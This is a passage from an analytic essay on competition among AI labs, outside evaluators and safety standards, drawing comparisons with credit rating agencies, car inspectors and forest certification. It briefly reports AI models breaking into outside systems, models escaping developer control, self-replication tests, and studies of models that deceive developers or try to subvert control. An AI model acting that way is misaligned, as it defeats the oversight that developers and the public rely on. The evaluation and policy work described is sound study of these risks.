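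Zarkesh argues that if Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier by saying that it can't trust others to lead, each sign that a competitor is trustworthy makes Anthropic's work harder to defend. Its staff therefore have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. In November OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text and which labs normally keep secret. Zarkesh calls this a "true olive branch" because such figures could help the labs agree on a common pace, but fears that Anthropic will find reasons to reject any agreement under which it would lose its position.

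OpenAI may have had its own motives, as Zarkesh acknowledges, since a limit based on perplexity might suit it better than its rivals. But the point about incentives applies to anyone who uses the preemption argument. If the race to the top succeeds, founders who entered because their competitors were reckless lose one of their reasons for competing. They are therefore poorly placed to notice when those competitors improve, even if they caused the improvement.

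Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and posts as So8res, isn't sure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that made it seem necessary. By this standard, Anthropic's public advocacy matters more than its own safeguards. Amodei could point to his calls for legislation and for coordination with China. Soares would answer that the company still softens its warnings, as when Amodei told the television interviewer Anderson Cooper that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

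CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, doubts that influence is Anthropic's real plan. CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that it means to race to the most capable AI it can control, use its lead to do alignment research, and then have a far more powerful AI carry out a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that would end the danger from everyone else. That plan is a version of displacement, which Amodei denies pursuing. CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices and that its models are better behaved than OpenAI's, but objects that, on present trends, its lead will be less than a month, too short for the plan to work. This objection is reasonable, given how quickly OpenAI tied the November record.

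### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Anthropic could have both raised its rivals' safety standards and sped them up. The dispute is about which effect is larger, and some observations would be stronger evidence for one than for the other.

| Observation | Suggests mainly better conduct | Suggests mainly more speed |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' response to the 14-day wait, which no law requires | they adopt it or something stricter | they keep using new models at once |
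| Rivals' internal plans from before each Anthropic launch | release dates stayed the same afterwards | they brought releases forward |
| Rivals' policies after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | they kept their own limits | they loosened them and cited Anthropic |
| Open-weight lag after Anthropic blocks suspicious accounts | little change | the lag grows |
| Least careful labs, such as those that skipped the Seoul commitments | they adopt costly safeguards | they copy only capabilities |

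The waiting period is a better test than the 2023 policy was, because companies have no summit deadline as another reason to adopt it. It would be a weaker test if Congress seemed about to require a waiting period, since a company might then adopt one early to influence the law. Internal plans would be the best evidence on speed, and such documents have become public through lawsuits. If OpenAI's schedules from before Claude Code already included a coding agent for April 2025, that part of the claim that Anthropic sped up its rivals would be wrong.

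Anthropic could publish some of the missing information. It knows roughly when its recruits mentioned particular practices to other companies. If it released a dated list, outsiders could check whether competitors adopted those practices soon afterwards, and whether they did so more often when Anthropic was ahead. It could also say before January what results would lead it to extend the pretraining delay. A longer delay would be most informative if OpenAI or Google had just released a better model, because Anthropic would be giving up the lead that Amodei considers so useful.

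## Competing evaluators: rating agencies, auditors and AI testing organisations

Independent evaluators working inside the labs could see some of the records that would show how Anthropic affects its rivals. But evaluators also compete with each other. AI testing is too new for anyone to know whether a strict tester that arrives early keeps lenient ones out. However, companies have paid outsiders to judge them for more than a century, and economists have measured how competition affects those judgements.

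### A third rating agency

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The borrower usually pays the agency, and investors use the rating free of charge. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business for decades. Fitch, founded in 1913, stayed small until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry grew from under 10 percent in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

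Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this variation to compare ratings from its two older rivals, Moody's and S&P, at different levels of competition. Where Fitch had a larger share, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond prices less closely. S&P's ratings also predicted default less well. Firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

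Accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which is evidence against the possibility that Fitch grew fastest where defaults were hard to predict. But the result is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings.

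Becker and Milbourn suggest that the older agencies had less reason to protect their reputations. An agency may lose a customer by giving an honest but unwelcome rating, and it accepts the loss because a good reputation brings in future business. If a competitor is likely to take much of that business anyway, the reputation is worth less. Defaults are also rare and may come years later, so investors are slow to notice bad ratings, and catastrophes caused by AI would be rarer still.

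If Becker and Milbourn are right, the older agencies' standards fell even though they were first and well respected, and even though borrowers kept using them. Moody's and S&P also rated more than 99.95 percent of the bonds that Fitch rated. The pattern for government ratings is more mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, from 2000 to 2016 Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller and apparently more lenient agency, gained share. Pressure from regulators made the agencies less tempted to win business with generous ratings.

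### Car inspectors in New York

New York requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested at private businesses, most of which also do repairs. The state fixes the price of a test, so these businesses can compete by being lenient rather than by charging less, for example by erasing a car's stored fault codes before the test. Owners whose cars fail are 11 percent less likely to return the next year, and they may take their repairs elsewhere too.

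*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010, adjusting for each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each additional facility within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so one more competitor turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first competitor had about three times the average effect.

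Two comparisons suggest that competition caused the leniency. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't become more lenient when other testing facilities were nearby. The effect of competition was also concentrated in cars built before 2001, for which the rules made cheating easier, and was almost absent in newer ones.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that new entrants lead the race to the bottom, because each nearby competitor raised a new facility's pass rate about four times as much as an established one's. But their estimates also imply that a new facility with no competitors nearby passed about 1 percentage point fewer cars than an established one would have. By the same estimates, a new facility became more lenient than an established one only when it had at least five competitors nearby. Most new facilities had fewer, so being new did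 not in itself make a facility lax.

The state tried to catch cheats. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, at least one at every facility, and revoked 66 licences.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 factories, run with the state's regulator. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

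Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates, although 59 percent actually did. The new terms made auditors 80 percent less likely to report a violation as compliance. The factories cut their pollution in response, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the terms of the work and not just from who did it. A founder who promises to be a stricter tester is offering a better person for the job, but the terms of the job may matter more. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

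### Why arriving first may not help

A lab that chooses its own tester has to weigh the trust that a strict report earns against the trouble it may cause. Let f_S be the chance that a strict tester's findings delay a release, f_L the same chance for a lenient tester, and C the cost of a delay. T is the extra amount that a strict report is worth to the lab because customers, investors or regulators trust it more. The lab prefers the strict tester when

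**T > (f_S − f_L) · C**

If the strict tester is 20 percentage points more likely than the lenient one to cause a delay, and a delay costs $100 million, the strict report has to be worth at least $20 million more to the lab. The formula doesn't include who arrived first, so an early start helps only if it gives the tester a reputation that raises T. That requires outsiders to be able to tell a strict report from a lenient one.

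Labs could also get favourable reports from honest testers by shopping around. If each of three testers has a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gives a clean report is 27 percent. A lab that could hide the other reports could then show only the clean one. Adding more testers, even strict ones, makes this easier unless each can publish its findings.

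### METR's place in the field

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became an independent organisation in December 2023. It says its purpose is to inform the public about "the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems". It has tested models before release. It has also searched for weaknesses in the systems labs use to monitor their own AI agents, first at Anthropic and seven months later at OpenAI.

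METR relies on donations, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Because METR loses no fee if a lab drops it, it avoids part of the pressure that New York's car inspectors face. But it can't assess a lab that shuts it out, and it would then have less to offer the public and its donors. The risk of losing access therefore puts some of the same pressure on METR that the risk of losing fees puts on testers in other markets.

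METR has argued for something close to the opposite of preemption. Its staff have said they don't want their presence to discourage competing evaluators, and that labs' reluctance to share information limits outside testing more than METR's own capacity does. Other evaluators have since entered the field, including Apollo Research, which dates its founding to May 2023 and specialises in AI systems that deceive their developers (Apollo Research, 2024). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

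METR's early entry clearly didn't keep other evaluators out. It may have attracted them by showing that labs would let outsiders in, much as the first restaurants in Chinese cities attracted others. No lenient tester is known to have stayed away because METR got there first. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) presents a model in which markets with many small firms resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising. Evaluators have specialised to some extent, but this wouldn't help much if a lab could choose which speciality to leave out of its testing.

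There is some evidence that a strict evaluator can keep a lab's business. In a public review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses an unreleased model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo cites a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face that began much earlier in development.

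An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can watch training, read internal documents and talk to staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15, 2026 that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

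Anthropic used that right three weeks later, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate worry, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead.

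METR had encountered less redaction when its access was shallower. It said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Deeper access lets an evaluator learn more, but the public may not be able to check much of it. METR can at least disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them.

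On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, including Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates how models behave.

| Evaluator and lab | Scope | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | six people with employee-like access | no veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
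| METR at OpenAI | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo at OpenAI | six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert control | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
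| Goodfire at OpenAI | analysis of model internals during training | mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. One limit is that Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

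Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. This is the most serious restriction, because Apollo thinks these models may pose some of the worst risks. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

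### Did OpenAI follow Anthropic?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that Altman responded to Amodei's pledge on September 12 by promising evaluators employee-level access at OpenAI too. Amodei's pledge probably prompted Altman's, given the timing and similar wording.

The November agreements are harder to attribute to Anthropic's example. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitment under the White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. It had also worked with METR and Apollo before, so it might have given some outside evaluators access anyway.

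OpenAI's pilot was closer to the accord than to Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some credit for acting voluntarily, but sees the terms as a retreat. As with the Responsible Scaling Policy, a rival copied Anthropic's general idea more readily than its most demanding part. OpenAI may still go further, since it and Transluce intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

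Critics doubt that even Anthropic's version amounts to oversight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the labs, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside. These points show that METR is not a regulator, but they are weaker evidence that its findings are lenient, given how it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in May.

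### When a test helps the developers

A strict tester can also speed up the work it is testing. In November 2024 Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the capability index, released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take specialists hours or days. The best models solved under 2 percent. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known.

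Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open with its contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set to check the results. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10 percent. The two results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI had used a different version and more computing power in its own test. But customers learned from Epoch that the product they could buy was weaker than the December figure suggested.

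FrontierMath's few hundred problems can't teach a model much mathematics, even if a developer breaks a promise not to train on them. They are valuable to a developer because they show which training methods work. If Epoch had refused, OpenAI could have paid mathematicians to write similar problems for private use, and would probably have lost little time. The public would then have had no benchmark and no independent score. This is a fairly good preemption argument for building FrontierMath, but it doesn't justify keeping the funding secret.

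Epoch AI now has less need for such contracts. Its *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, in October 2026.

In April 2025 Besiroglu left to found Mechanize with two Epoch colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose views on extinction and AI companies are discussed in the first section. The company aims to automate all work, and it builds simulated workplaces where AI models can practise and developers can test them. Testing and training need many of the same skills, because developers can also train a model on a task that evaluators can score automatically. The founders have argued that full automation is inevitable, so the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start it.

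Mechanize is a clear case of staff leaving an evaluation organisation, Epoch, to start a company that speeds up AI. They gained experience, contacts and a reputation at Epoch, but they might have started a similar company without having worked there, and other firms also sell AI training environments, as Mechanize does. People who fund evaluators to reduce risk should count such departures as a possible downside. How large it is depends on how scarce the skills are outside evaluation organisations.

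### When a test looks like approval

Outside tests can make a release look safer than it is. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described tests in which the team that became METR found that early versions of the model couldn't yet copy themselves and acquire resources on their own. The team hadn't tested the version that OpenAI released, but a reader could easily have taken the tests for independent approval of it.

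METR has responded by saying openly what it can't vouch for. It has denied having official oversight of the labs, and in January 2025 it argued that testing models before release was not enough to manage their risks. Apollo makes the same point about tests of finished models. These warnings help people who read them, but an investor or legislator may remember only that an outside group tested the model.

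No law required an outside test before GPT-4's release, so OpenAI would probably have released it without one. A tester's approval will matter more if governments accept a clean report as a reason to leave a lab alone. A lab would then gain more from a lenient tester than it does now.

### Who chooses, who pays and who can publish

The older markets help to separate terms of access and payment that people often discuss together.

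| Testing arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond ratings | borrower | borrower |
| New York car inspections | car owner | car owner, at a fixed price |
| Gujarat, old system | factory | factory |
| Gujarat, experiment | researchers, at random | central fund |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | donors, with free model use from labs |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves staff | Transluce, with computing costs from OpenAI |

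AI evaluators have done more to avoid being paid by the companies they test than to stop those companies from choosing their testers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, another AI auditor, refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from several of those companies. Refusing cash is a safeguard, but New York shows that a fixed price doesn't prevent leniency when customers can still choose a friendlier tester. A donor-funded evaluator faces similar pressure, because a lab can stop sharing information with it.

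Random assignment would remove that pressure. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, has suggested pooled industry funding, which could work like Gujarat's central fund if somebody other than the labs assigned the evaluators. Labs would object that few organisations have the skills and security to do the work, and for now they'd be right. A regulator could start by drawing at random from a short list of qualified evaluators and having a second team repeat part of each assessment.

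Publication rights matter most while labs still choose their own evaluators. If an evaluator can report what the lab withheld, which findings the lab redacted and why the work ended, the lab can't quietly switch to a lenient evaluator. That raises T, the value of a strict report, because outsiders can see which labs avoided one. The right is much less useful if a lab can redact so much of the evidence that nobody else can judge the conclusion.

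An early entrant can do the most good by helping to set the terms on which evaluators work before those terms become customary. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If the established evaluators all refuse worse terms, a lab that wants an easier assessment will have to find a newcomer. But strict evaluators can't stop the newcomer from taking the job unless customers reject its reports or the law disallows them.

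Commercial firms with much larger budgets are now entering AI evaluation. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Under its own criteria, evaluators should be independent of the company they assess, but Accenture makes money by helping clients adopt AI, so it has more to lose than METR does from a damaging report about a leading supplier. If Accenture's reports are less critical than METR's on the same models, and Anthropic gives it more of the work, METR's early start will have done little to keep evaluations rigorous.

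## Competing standards: forest certification, industry codes and AI rules

An evaluator needs a standard to test against, and standards compete with one another much as evaluators do. People who write a strict standard usually hope it will keep a lax one from being adopted, while companies that write their own rules often hope legislators will then see no need for a law.

### How forest certification got its rivals

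Governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Environmental groups such as WWF turned instead to wood buyers, including the British hardware chain B&Q, and in 1993 they founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). The FSC sets rules for logging, independent certifiers check whether forests meet them, and shoppers can look for its label. Environmental, social and business members each hold a third of the votes.

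Timber companies responded almost at once. In 1994 the trade association of the large American forestry firms adopted the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), under which companies at first reported on their own compliance. In 1999 small forest owners in Europe, who thought the FSC expensive and too close to campaigners, set up the scheme now called PEFC. It endorses national schemes, and endorsed the SFI in 2005.

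The schemes' own counts give these approximate areas, in millions of hectares.

| Year | FSC | PEFC |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 20 | 30 |
| 2005 | 70 | 185 |
| 2010 | 135 | 230 |
| 2020 | 220 | 325 |
| 2023 | 160 | 295 |

PEFC's total jumped by 2005 largely because it endorsed North American schemes. Both totals fell after 2020 because the two schemes stopped certifying in Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine. The columns overlap because roughly 90 million hectares had both certificates by 2020.

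The FSC didn't keep weaker schemes out. It probably led to their creation (induced entry), because the American firms would have had little reason to write a sustainability scheme if customers hadn't started asking for the FSC's. That doesn't make founding the FSC a mistake, since the alternative was probably no certification at all. But a founder who expects a strict standard to forestall a lax one should ask whether anyone would write the lax one otherwise.

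### Did the rivals improve or did the FSC loosen?

The Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) introduced outside audits, moved control from the trade association to a separate board and tightened its rules on buying wood from other people's land. In a 2010 study of the competing schemes, Christine Overdevest found that their standards had ratcheted upwards, and gave much of the credit to campaigners who kept publishing comparisons with the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC).

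Those comparisons mattered because large buyers acted on them. Home Depot promised in 1999 to prefer FSC wood after a campaign against its stores. In 2004 advisers to the British government judged that PEFC and the SFI didn't yet guarantee sustainable timber for public contracts. Both schemes changed their rules, and the government accepted them the next year. The FSC was the benchmark in that case, but its rivals changed their rules because the government wouldn't accept a weaker standard.

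The FSC also relaxed its rules. At first a labelled product had to come entirely from certified forests. From 1997 the FSC allowed mixtures of certified and uncertified wood, which big retailers needed because certified wood was scarce. Competition can't fully explain this change, since a scheme with no rivals would also have needed more wood. Greenpeace International, an early supporter, let its membership lapse in 2018 and complained that the FSC protected forests inconsistently.

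The SFI is still less strict than the FSC on some points. It lets a company's clear-cuts average 120 acres, for example, while the FSC's American standard sets lower limits in several regions. Builders long had to use FSC wood to earn points under LEED, the main American green-building label. In 2016 LEED began to accept the other schemes as well, which meant the FSC could lose some of the few buyers its stricter standard depended on.

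All this evidence concerns the written rules rather than their effects. Allen Blackman and colleagues compared certified and uncertified forests in Mexico and found no sign that FSC certification had reduced deforestation there. Most certified forest is in Europe and North America, although alarm about tropical forests was a major reason the movement began. The loggers who most worried the founders were the least likely to join, and the AI developers that stayed out of the Seoul commitments were likewise the ones of most concern.

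### Standards that people want to share

Two forest labels can coexist for decades because a landowner gains little when the neighbours choose the same one. But technical standards, such as those for plugs, file formats and video cassettes, become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call a network effect.

Suppose a firm values a strict standard at 10 and a lax one at 14, because the lax one costs less to follow. Each firm already using a standard adds b to its value for the next one. If b is 0, every firm picks the lax standard. If b is 1, and nine firms use the strict standard while none use the lax one, the strict standard is worth 19 to a tenth firm and the lax one 14, so the tenth firm picks the strict one. When b is 1, each new firm picks the strict standard as long as it has over 4 more users than the lax one. The lax standard can attract firms even when neither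 standard has any users, and its growing lead can then keep later firms from choosing the strict one.

The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that small early events can permanently settle a contest between standards. Being first helps but doesn't guarantee success. Sony's Betamax, for example, lost to VHS even though it reached shops a year earlier.

AI's one contest of this kind began in November 2024, when Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI and Google announced support within five months, because a tool built for one company's models could then work with everyone's. No company had comparable reasons to copy Anthropic's promise to pause. A safety rule burdens the company that adopts it, and the burden doesn't shrink much when a competitor adopts it too. AI safety standards therefore resemble forest labels,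 with rival standards persisting unless somebody with authority, such as a regulator or an insurer, requires a single one.

### Regulating oneself to forestall a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, applies the economics of entry deterrence to politics. The entrant in the model is the public, which can organise and demand a law. Organising is costly, so firms can discourage it by cutting pollution just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

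In a simplified version, L is what a law would be worth to the public, c is the cost of campaigning for it, and v is the value of what firms do voluntarily. The public campaigns only if L − v is greater than c. Firms can therefore forestall the law by offering

**v = L − c**

If L is 100 and c is 30, firms offer 70. The public is as well off as it would be after a successful campaign, and the firms avoid the stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which such a bargain leaves everybody better off. They also found that American firms cut toxic chemical releases more in places where more people belonged to conservation groups. This fits the theory, though those places may differ in other ways.

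The bargain gets worse for the public as campaigning gets harder. With c at 60, firms need to offer only 40. This matters when promises are easy to withdraw. Suppose firms offer 70 during a scare, the campaign ends, and restarting it a year later would cost 60. The firms can then cut their effort to 40 without provoking a new campaign. The public may also overrate firms' efforts, which is easy with AI because outsiders can't see most of what firms do. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that the benefits depend on the effort being genuine and may be smaller than those of government regulation.

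Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, add time and boycotts to the analysis. In their model, self-regulation saves on administrative costs but causes delays. When a regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to preempt it, and activists continue boycotts to make public regulation more likely. For packaging rules, lower administrative costs may justify a delay of a few years, but for advanced AI, that delay could cover the whole period in which rules would matter.

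These models assume that voluntary action reduces the demand for law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments on American voters, activists reached through the conservation group Audubon, and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

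It's striking that activists and officials responded too, because they should be harder to placate than voters. But the experiments recorded what people said they wanted soon after learning about a programme, and a legislature may behave differently after months of lobbying and news. The finding about whole industries suggests testing voluntary AI codes by whether they cover the whole industry.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord

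Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, days after making voluntary safety promises to the White House. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum funds safety research and publishes advice on good practice, but it can't fine members that ignore it. The American forestry association was stricter in one respect, because it made the SFI a condition of membership and expelled some companies that didn't comply.

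The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 29, 2026, has broader political backing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish four layers of control:

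1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and stop it from breaking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks those controls
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they will help write the rules their auditors use. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". It also sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model, labs wouldn't keep a voluntary limit.

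The accord's timing fits the theory that companies regulate themselves to forestall laws, since it followed a summer in which AI models had broken into outside systems and demand for legislation was rising. Its coverage fits less well, because Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers didn't sign, and Malhotra and colleagues found the largest effect when every company joined. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

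There is little sign so far that the accord has reduced the pressure for law. Members of Congress kept proposing restrictions, and no state repealed its rules. Trump had resisted new AI safety rules before the accord, so the lack of a federal statute isn't evidence that it worked. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and the companies' best defence of voluntary codes is that such codes have become law before.

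### From company policies to state law

Anthropic made that case when it endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The company preferred federal rules but wrote that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It said the bill would require all large developers to follow practices the company already followed, which, as eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* explains, would stop rivals from dropping their safety commitments to gain an edge.

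The order of events supports the first half of this claim. Companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023 and promised at Seoul in 2024 to keep doing so. Three states have since required it by law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | required | required | required |
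| Outside audit | disclose whether used | disclose whether used | required, from 2028 |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that modest bills mirroring industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains that provision. Legislators also removed compulsory outside evaluation from SB 53 and RAISE before the final votes or signature.

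Voluntary codes may have helped legislators by showing which rules were workable, or they may have limited what legislators could pass. California suggests some of each. In a reply reprinted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, and that other parties were the obstacle. Illinois's audit requirement goes beyond what California and New York could agree on, which is evidence against a firm limit.

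The second half of Anthropic's claim, that the law would stop companies from backsliding, looks weaker. SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them decide what it contains and change it later if they publish the change and their reasons. Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

Companies can also keep their stricter promises in documents that the state can't enforce. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Amodei was answering, says that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that this framework contains nothing binding on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defends both documents on grounds of flexibility. Lawyers would probably advise any company to do the same, because a promise becomes riskier once a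 state can enforce it. Legislators mainly took from the voluntary codes the duty to have a framework and publish it, and left the hardest promises voluntary.

### A draft that would override the states

In June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

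Two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, already had a rival bill. They had circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act in June, and they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The June draft closely tracked the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law.

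Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two main ways. Both bills required outside evaluators, but Anthropic's set no standards for them and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price, much as New York's car inspectors compete by being lenient.

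Anthropic's draft would also make a dangerous model hard to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend the model.

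The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't require it to weigh the harm of not blocking it. States couldn't suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a court order blocking a model harder to get than it is under existing law.

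Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a court between itself and the executive branch. The defence department had called it a supply-chain risk in February, and in June the government used export controls to restrict its two most advanced models. But a rule designed to protect a careful company from an unfair government would also protect careless companies. The draft did have better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research, as Hashim acknowledges.

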